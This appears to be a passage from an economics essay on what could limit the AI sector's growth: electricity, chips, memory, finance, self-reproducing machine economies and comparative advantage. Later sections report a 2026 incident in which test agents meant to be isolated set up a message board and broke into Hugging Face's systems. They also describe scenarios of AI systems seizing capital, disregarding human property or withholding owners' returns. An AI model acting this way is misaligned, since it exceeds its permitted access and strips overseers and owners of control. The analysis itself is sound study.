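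Outbidding other users for electricity, as the sector does in the table, gives it only a one-time gain, since going from 1% of the supply to half of it takes fewer than six doublings. Using less electricity per unit of output helps for longer. If the sector cut its needs per unit by 20% every year, it could still grow by 29% a year after taking all the supply. It could also build its own power stations, but it would need turbines, fuel and land.

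The table assumes that nothing can replace electricity. With a CES function, the earlier rule for value shares also applies to the sector's costs:

growth rate of (cost of the input / cost of everything else) = ((1 − σ)/σ) × (g_other − g_input)

If the sector's other inputs double every year and σ is 0.5, electricity's share of costs rises from 5% to half in about four and a half years. If σ is 1, the share stays at 5%, and the shortage lowers the sector's continuous growth rate only from 69% to 66%. A shortage therefore matters most when substitution is difficult. Substitution is usually hardest in the short run, because a finished data centre cannot run without power, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere or with more efficient chips.

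### Food, coal and land in industrial Britain

David Ricardo argued in 1815 that food would eventually stop industrial growth. As the population grew, farmers would have to cultivate worse land, and grain would become more expensive, which would benefit landowners. Employers would have to pay higher wages so that workers could still eat, and this would reduce profits until nobody had a reason to invest.

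In Ranis and Fei's three stages, this can happen even without worse land. Suppose 100 farm workers grow 100 units of food and eat one each. If 20 workers who add nothing to the harvest leave for factories, the farms can spare 20 units, one for each factory worker. If another 20 leave who each added half a unit, the harvest falls to 90. The remaining 60 farmers eat 60 units, which leaves 30 for 40 factory workers. Food prices and factory wages then rise unless farms produce about 11% more or the country imports food. Theodore Schultz used the term "food problem" for the predicament of countries that need most of their resources to feed themselves.

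Britain escaped partly by importing grain, as Ricardo had hoped when he campaigned for free trade. Parliament repealed the main import restrictions in 1846, and by the First World War about four-fifths of Britain's wheat came from abroad.

Coal relieved a similar shortage of land for fuel. Wrigley calculated that replacing England's coal with firewood would have required woodland covering about 13% of the country in 1750, 35% in 1800 and 150% in 1850. Industry also helped to supply coal, since steam engines pumped water out of the mines and railways carried the coal to customers.

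Kenneth Pomeranz argued in 2000 that coal and the Americas together explain why Britain industrialised and the richest parts of China did not. He estimated that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have required 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

Such figures exaggerate the constraint, because they assume Britain would have wanted the same amount of cloth at any price. At higher prices, people would have bought less cloth, more linen, or cotton from elsewhere. Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor simulated British trade in 2008 and found that trade was vital to industrialisation, but that Britain could have managed without the Americas by trading with other regions. Clark and David Jacks concluded in 2007 that owning coal reserves added very little to English incomes. These results depend on how easily buyers and suppliers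 could have adjusted, but they make it doubtful that any single input was indispensable.

The British case is also only partly comparable to a worldwide AI sector. Britain was a small part of the world economy and could draw on other countries' land. AI companies can move data centres to places with spare power, but they cannot import electricity or chips from elsewhere if the whole world is short of them.

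### AI's share of electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their total use will roughly double by 2030 and that use by AI-focused data centres will triple. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA expects AI data centres to need an extra 350 TWh a year by then. If tripling adds 350 TWh, AI data centres used about 175 TWh in 2025.

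World electricity use was 28,600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, as Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports. AI's share was therefore only about 0.6%. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the trade site Enlit World. If that rate continued while world use grew by 3.7% a year, the result would be:

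| Year | AI's use, TWh | World use, TWh | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 175 | 28,600 | 0.6% |
| 2030 | 1,330 | 34,300 | 3.9% |
| 2033 | 4,490 | 38,200 | 12% |
| 2037 | 22,700 | 44,200 | 51% |

The conflict with other users would start long before AI used half the world's electricity. In 2033, AI's use would grow by about 1,500 TWh and total supply by less than 1,400, so everyone else would have to use less than the year before. Either AI's growth would have to slow by then, or the world would have to build power stations much faster.

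The IEA expects growth in AI's electricity use to slow to about 25% a year, enough to triple use in five years. At that rate, AI would use only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2030. Better efficiency alone will not necessarily slow this growth. Enlit World reports that the electricity needed per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, but total use has still risen quickly because people use AI more and for heavier tasks.

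Local shortages are already much more serious than the world share suggests. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, though the IEA does not expect companies to build them all. Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026.

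Power grids take longer to expand than data centres take to build. Companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in less than two years, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows from satellite images and permits. Power lines can take several times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power stations, batteries and large consumers, are waiting for grid connections. The IEA estimates that annual grid spending must rise by about half, from $400 billion, to meet demand in 2030.

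Some AI companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. By August 2026, developers had planned about 180 gigawatts of American gas plants linked to data centres, nearly the gas capacity of the European Union. But gas turbines are also in short supply, so many of these plants may open late or never.

AI companies could afford much more expensive electricity. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, electricity cost about 4.3% of the value of AI output, so quadrupling its price would add only about 13 percentage points. The IEA has not yet found a clear link between data-centre growth and electricity prices. This is only weak evidence that supply is ample, because prices also barely move in the first years of the simple model.

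### Chips and skilled workers

Chips are a tighter limit, because AI already uses a large share of the most advanced ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The sector has therefore not kept the growth rate of its fastest phase, contrary to the second premise, that its growth rate holds. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

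AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. Soto and colleagues describe it as a binding constraint and report that two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes it. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory already goes to AI and similar computing, so AI companies cannot get much more by outbidding other buyers. Manufacturers can switch production to it from the memory used in phones and laptops, but Micron, the third large producer, has said that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte.

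A new memory factory takes years to build and equip. Until more open, producers can charge very high prices. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) attributes this partly to the industry's consolidation into three suppliers. Producers may also build cautiously, because the industry has often lost money when new factories opened just as demand fell. The IEA expects shortages of memory, power equipment and advanced packaging, which joins chips together, to last for years, so it has lowered its forecast of data centres' electricity use.

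Skilled labour is harder to measure. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and their number normally grows by around 1% a year, but nobody publishes a reliable figure for how many work on data centres. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, but higher pay can attract electricians from housing and other construction much sooner. AI companies can therefore probably keep building, though this would delay other construction.

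### Finance from other businesses

Most of the money for data centres has come from the old economy too, because advertising, online shopping and conventional software earn much of the big technology companies' cash. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) had been growing by about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations grew by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

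In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion they earned in cash from operations, as Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. They found some of the money by cutting purchases of their own shares by 83%, to $13.6 billion. They can't repeat a cut that large, so further growth in spending has to be funded by higher earnings, borrowing or new shares.

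The largest technology companies still have plenty of money to borrow. The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year, and their capital spending in 2026 is less than 3% of that, at $777 billion according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If their spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030, or nearly a fifth of world investment even if the total also grew. Lenders would then have to divert much more money from housing and other industry, and would probably demand higher interest.

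Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease, although Anthropic's annual revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the wider building programme. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. The guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while the rest pays 8.5% and is repaid last.

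The Information, a technology news site, describes capital as the main bottleneck instead. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Both accounts could be accurate, because The Information's panel was made up of smaller cloud companies, which can't count on a supplier like Broadcom to support their debt. But such guarantees protect lenders less well in a general slump, since weak demand for AI would hurt both Broadcom and Anthropic.

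Recent spending plans suggest that physical supply is the more immediate problem for the largest firms. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In the same quarter, the four biggest spenders together still invested 84% more than a year earlier.

After 2027 finance may matter more. Vanguard presents analysts' forecasts in which investment levels off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, constant spending of that size would eventually only replace what wears out, though computing could still grow as chips improved. The flat forecasts are not strong evidence that growth will stop, since forecasts several years ahead are often flat only because analysts have little to base them on.

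### Investment and automation in GATE

Shortages of different inputs interact, because a more productive AI sector can pay for more of all of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this process. Investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks and more of each. This raises total output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

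Without friction, a profitable opportunity in this model could attract enormous investment at once, so *GATE* includes adjustment costs that make rapid expansion more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that each percentage point of annual growth in the stock of computing adds half a percent to the cost of the last chips installed. If chips are worth 30% more than their ordinary cost, investors stop when the stock has grown by 60%. They can expand by another 60% the next year from a larger base, so adjustment costs slow the sector's growth without limiting its eventual size.

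The forecasts in *GATE* depend on assumptions that users choose, such as how much computing full automation would require, how well AI complements human work and how quickly hardware reaches its physical limits. Growth can accelerate as automation and investment reinforce each other, but bottlenecks in tasks that AI cannot yet do slow it down. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land. If investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, they invest less and automation comes later.

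The standard version of *GATE* assumes a planner who invests to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Real companies don't coordinate this well, and their discoveries benefit competitors, so they may spend too little on research. An optional setting accounts for this. *GATE* also leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of work and productivity growth unrelated to AI. In the model, displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again, though most real cases would fall in between.

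The most important weakness of *GATE* for studying input limits is that it offers only a few ways to vary how easily capital and labour can replace scarce resources. In the electricity example, the ease of replacement determined whether a shortage barely mattered or stopped the sector's fast growth.

### Limits that delay and limits that cap

Suppose an AI sector with 0.8% of output could double every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and relative prices stay constant. The sector would pass half of output in about seven years. If shortages held its growth to 25% a year for the first five years, it would take about 11 years. At 25% growth throughout, it would take 25 years. But if the sector depended on an input whose supply grew by 4% a year, and could neither use less of it per unit of output nor replace it, it would take about 500 years.

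Most of the shortages of 2026 look temporary. Companies can build more power lines, turbines and memory factories, and people can train as electricians. High prices encourage both, but several of these projects take longer than the AI sector's current doubling time. A sector that outgrows each new round of supply could therefore face one shortage after another and never return to its earlier growth rate, even if no single input set a permanent limit.

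Finance could limit the AI sector's growth if customers won't pay enough for AI, because lenders can wait some years for revenue but not indefinitely. Governments could also limit growth for as long as they refused permits, although companies could move to other countries unless those governments refused them too.

If computing stays scarce, the effect on AI's value share is less clear than the effect on its growth, because AI prices fall more slowly and buyers may spend more on a smaller quantity.

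## A machine economy growing beside a slower human one

A machine economy is a set of AI systems, robots and factories that produces most of its own inputs, such as power stations, chips and more robots, with little human labour. Nobody has built one. It would depend much less than other sectors on what the old economy could spare, so it could in principle keep doubling for as long as it found energy, materials and land, while the human economy around it grew at its usual pace.

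### Degrees of autonomy

A sector can be nearly autonomous in one respect and far from it in another. Nobody publishes figures for how much the AI sector supplies itself, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Need | Full self-supply | The AI sector in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Robots build and run power stations | People build and run nearly all of them |
| Chips | Automated factories make chips and chipmaking machines | The factories are highly automated, but people run, repair and equip them |
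| Buildings | Robots put up data centres and factories | Human crews do almost all the work |
| Repairs | Robots replace failed parts, including their own | Software finds many faults, and technicians fix them |
| Labour | AI and robots do every job | AI writes much of the software but does little physical work |
| Decisions | AI systems choose what to build and how much to reinvest | AI systems carry out tasks, while people set goals and budgets |

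The machine economy is most advanced in software. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But he compares an AI system running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand. In their accounts for an AI island, Korinek and McKelvey count chips, buildings and electricity as imports.

A machine economy that makes 95% of what it needs can still depend on people for its growth. Suppose it starts at 1% of the size of the human economy and buys inputs worth 5% of its own output from the human economy, which can spare 5% of its output. The machine economy reaches that limit when the two economies are the same size, after six to seven doublings. If it needed to buy only 1%, it could grow to five times the size of the human economy, but that is only 2.3 more doublings.

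The number of robots is a poor measure of autonomy. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) distinguish robots built in human-run factories from robots that other robots help to make. Robots can sustain their own growth only if they make new ones faster than old ones wear out. If a tenth wear out each year, 100 robots have to make more than ten a year.

Zaccone and colleagues use an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and their main scenario has a billion by 2050. The number would double every 18 months for 25 years, with human-run industry making all of the robots. Fast growth in the number of robots would therefore not show that a self-reproducing loop had begun.

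### The self-reproducing loop

If machines can make every part of a new machine, and their owners replace what wears out before dividing up the rest, then:

growth rate = (output per unit of capital − wear) × share reinvested

Suppose that robots, factories and power stations worth $100 million produce $90 million of new equipment a year, after covering materials and energy, while $10 million of equipment wears out. The net gain is 80% a year. If the owners reinvest all of it, the stock of equipment doubles in 0.693/0.8 years, or a little over ten months. If they reinvest half and sell the rest to people, it doubles in 21 months.

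Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, gets similar figures from official data. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all output were reinvested in production. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his more technical account, this economy grows by 79% a year if factories run as intensively as in a national emergency. Output still doubles in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes and factories run no harder than today.

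Today's factories still need workers, so Americans reinvest far less. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the one to three years it takes to build power plants and advanced factories. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves every two years and owners use three quarters of them to build more, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half.

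MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as a person on $50,000 a year could earn $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. Binder, who assumes a cheaper robot, gets six weeks. But both calculations value the robot's work at human wages, which would fall as robots became common. They also leave out the mines and factories the robots would need. Binder finds that physical equipment would limit growth even if labour were free. The payback time is therefore better evidence of how eagerly investors would start building than of how fast the whole economy could grow.

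The shortest estimates are the most speculative. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of software copies of human brains, Hanson imagines an economy that doubles every month or so, a figure based partly on extrapolation from earlier growth modes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times of days or weeks may eventually be possible, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. Flies are complex, but they grow on ready-made food and don't have to produce chips or steel. Their growth shows that fast self-reproduction is physically possible, but it is only weak evidence that industry could achieve it.

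### From today's economy to the loop

Binder's one-year doubling applies to an economy that is already largely heavy industry. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to switch at once. In his simulation of the switch, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

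Robot production is also starting from a low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production doubles about every three years, averaged across all kinds of robots. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but output cannot grow much faster than its recent trend until new factories open.

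All these estimates assume AI that can do the work, including physical work. Binder thinks an AI system that could do every remote job could also control robots, though he acknowledges current systems are not close to that. He assumes matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion calculations a second. On that assumption, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. But plausible estimates of the brain's computation span a factor of ten thousand. If the true number were a hundred times higher than he assumes, the same server would replace about one worker.

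*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which physical work takes ten million times as much computing per hour as office work. Machines can do the office work after 11.5 years and the physical work only after 92. The gap is so long because computing grows by just 20% a year in the example. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as recent sales of AI computing power, a machine economy would still depend on people for physical work for almost 18 years.

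A few tasks that only people could do might not limit growth for a while. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before labour ran short. He expects people to have automated the last tasks by then. That is plausible if the tasks are hard to automate for technical reasons, but not if the law requires a person to do them. The workers would also have to learn the right skills, which in past transitions often took a generation.

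### Materials, time, regulation and demand

Raw materials seem unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's data, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. He estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton as they moved to poorer deposits. This extra equipment, together with more expensive iron and other ores, lowers the growth rate by only about two percentage points.

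Oil is a bigger problem. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Later doublings need much more material. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that building enough solar panels to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in all known and estimated deposits. They argue that ordinary rock contains far more copper and that engineers could find substitutes. This seems reasonable for copper, since aluminium can replace it in many uses. A commenter on Binder's series raises a harder case, estimating that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

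Slow construction has a larger effect than mining, because equipment produces nothing while it waits for a building to open. In the example with $90 million of output, an average delay of three months lengthens the doubling time from a little over 10 months to about 12.5, and a one-year delay lengthens it to 18. Binder likewise finds that lags leave the doubling time well under two years. But his averages could hide a single very slow industry. Commenters suggest advanced chipmaking, and Binder acknowledges that the tables may obscure it by including it in a larger sector.

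Regulation could stop the loop more completely. Binder, like Christiano, doubts that every country would forbid it, and with output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers why competition makes restraint unstable. The argument assumes the permissive country can obtain everything it needs. The few governments that regulate the three big memory-chip makers could hold back a rival that had plenty of land and ore but no chip industry, though only until the rival could make its own chips.

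Another commenter asks who would buy all these goods if people don't want a new car every other day. Ordinary wants would sustain demand for some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Growth beyond that would need other motives, such as an arms race, space settlement or owners' desire for more factories, because investors who only wanted to sell consumer goods would stop building when they ran out of customers.

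*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assesses nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. That conclusion still seems right. Binder's tables make slow growth hard to defend if machines can do all the work, but they don't provide evidence that machines will do so soon.

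### How the human share could vanish without human output falling

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the relation between the human and machine economies with one production function:

output = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, which includes chips and robots. H is human thinking, and AI is the work of AI software. G combines the two into instructions for the machines, and F combines instructions with capital. Machines and instructions are complements, because a robot is useless without something to control it and instructions are useless without equipment. The scenarios differ in how well AI replaces human thinking and in who owns the results:

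| Scenario | Human thinking and AI | Long-run income |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Complements | Goes to capital and people |
| Partial automation | Substitutes in some essential tasks only | Goes to capital and people |
| Transformative AI | Substitutes in every essential task | Goes almost entirely to physical capital |
| Dual economy | Substitutes, and AI systems own some capital | Goes increasingly to AI systems |
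| AI economy | AI systems take control of all capital | AI systems decide what people get |

AI software's share of income shrinks toward zero in the first three scenarios. If people remain essential, their work is scarce relative to AI. If AI can do everything, companies can copy it onto every available chip, so chips and robots become the scarce input.

In the dual economy, AI systems respect human property, and both sides accumulate capital. Suppose the human economy produces 100 units and grows by 2% a year, while the machine economy starts with 1 unit and doubles every two years. After 20 years the human economy produces 149 units and the machine economy 1,024, so the human share of output has fallen from 99% to 13%. After 40 years human output has more than doubled, to 221 units, but its share is about 0.02%.

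This arithmetic assumes that the human economy keeps its land, energy and materials. Growiec and colleagues think the two economies might come into conflict over these on a finite planet, and that the AI systems might then stop respecting human property. When farming spread, foragers kept much of their land only where farmers had little use for it.

The vanishing human share also depends on people being unable or unwilling to invest in the machine economy. If they owned part of it, earned the same return as the AI systems and reinvested the same fraction, their share of capital would stay constant. It would shrink if they reinvested less, or if AI systems used capital more productively and kept the extra return. The scenario therefore describes one possible outcome of full automation, in which the human economy runs on its own labour and equipment.

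Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023 how such a separation could happen without a takeover. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Mines supply robot factories, which supply power companies, which supply the mines. Together, these companies can become self-contained and keep growing even if they sell little to people. Their demand for resources can eventually threaten what people need to live, even if no single company intends this. A weakness of the story is that shareholders and governments would have to keep allowing it, perhaps for years, even though the companies' growth would be hard to miss.

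### Firms made of AI agents

For machines to trade mainly with one another, AI systems would have to run whole firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, examine when they could outcompete human firms. In their model, a firm's output depends on how skilled its members are and how well they coordinate. Adding members lets a firm divide the work more finely, but messages get lost and people pursue their own goals. In their main example:

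best firm size = 1.75/(1 − coordination) − 1

If coordination is 0.75, which is typical for the people in the example, the best group size is six. At 0.96 it is about 43. At 1 or above there is no best size, because every new member adds more than the last. Copies of one AI model might reach that level, since they can share their complete working notes and have the same objective.

AI agents do not yet coordinate reliably. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that systems of several agents fail on 41% to 87% of tasks in common benchmarks. They also treat an incident in July 2026 as a coordination failure. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test, which were supposed to be isolated, set up their own message board, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face instead of doing their assigned task. But the incident also suggests that agents can already organise a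 large joint effort.

In the model, people can lose their jobs gradually or all at once. If AI becomes more skilled inside a firm that employs both people and AI, the firm gradually replaces its human specialists. If AI gets better at coordinating, firms made only of AI agents can suddenly undercut human firms. In one example, specialist employment drops from twelve to zero when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well below the point where firm size becomes unlimited. These results depend on chosen numbers, but they suggest that stable employment would be weak evidence that human firms were safe.

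### Comparative advantage and the working horse

The theory of comparative advantage explains why people might keep working even if machines were better at everything. A country can gain by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself, because this frees its workers for what they do best. In the same way, machines could specialise in the jobs where they were furthest ahead and leave the others to people.

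The theory doesn't determine how much those jobs would pay. In Imas and colleagues' main example, specialists earn 4.15 before AI arrives, 2.90 when firms can use AI of average human ability, and 0.39 when AI is better than any person at each task. Even then, all the specialists stay employed because the alternative to working is worth only 0.25. If it were worth 0.5, they would be better off quitting.

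Suppose a person's best job is preparing tax returns, at one an hour. A machine prepares ten an hour and has an even larger advantage in every other job. If there were only a few machines, their owners would use them for those other jobs, and people could earn a good living from tax returns. But if companies can build more machines and each costs $2 an hour to run, nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents a return, or $400 for a year of 2,000 hours.

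Suppose a field can either feed five people or hold solar panels for which an AI company would pay $20,000 a year in rent. Food from the field then has to cost at least $4,000 a year per person just to cover the rent. The field's owner collects the $20,000, while the tax preparer has work but can't afford to eat. Cheap machine labour would make many goods cheaper, but not necessarily those that need land or energy the machine economy could also use.

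Working horses show that this can happen. By commonly cited figures, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Railways had earlier increased the demand for horses to carry goods to and from stations, but tractors and lorries then took over the horses' work. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but that wage became too low to pay for their feed. Growing the feed had taken up roughly a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could now use for something else.

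Leontief, who developed input-output analysis, expected many workers to be displaced as horses were. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that comparative advantage guarantees a living, but people differ from horses in important ways. People own nearly all the world's property, and a person with enough shares or land could live well even if their wage fell to zero. People can also vote to tax the machine economy and share out the proceeds. They are customers too, and machines have so far produced mostly for them.

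These advantages depend on one another. People without wages can be customers only if they have property or receive transfers, and property is worth something only while courts and governments protect it. Ownership is also very unequal, so many people would rely on the vote.

Binder argues that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could make every country resemble a state funded by oil. Norway's example suggests that such a state can remain democratic, but Norway's democratic institutions were well established before it found oil.

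### Ownership by people, control by machines

People can own a machine economy without controlling it. Many shareholders today couldn't judge most of their companies' decisions, but they can replace the managers and demand dividends. If AI systems made every decision too quickly for anyone to check, shareholders would still legally own the factories, but they would need the power to intervene to protect their income.

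In the self-reproducing loop, that power is mostly control over how much of the gain is reinvested. With a net gain of 80% a year, owners who insist on half of it receive $40 million in the first year from $100 million of machines, and this income doubles every 21 months. If the AI managers reinvest everything, the owners receive nothing, though their fortune doubles every ten months. The managers could defend this for a long time, since they could always promise larger payments later, and any company that paid dividends would fall behind its competitors.

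Machines could gain ownership as well as control. Growiec and colleagues mention that governments might grant AI systems legal personhood, and that AI systems might otherwise act through human front men or outside the law. People in the human economy would lose as much income as if foreigners owned the machines. But they could bargain with foreign owners who need food, customers and allies, while a self-sufficient machine economy would need none of these from humans.
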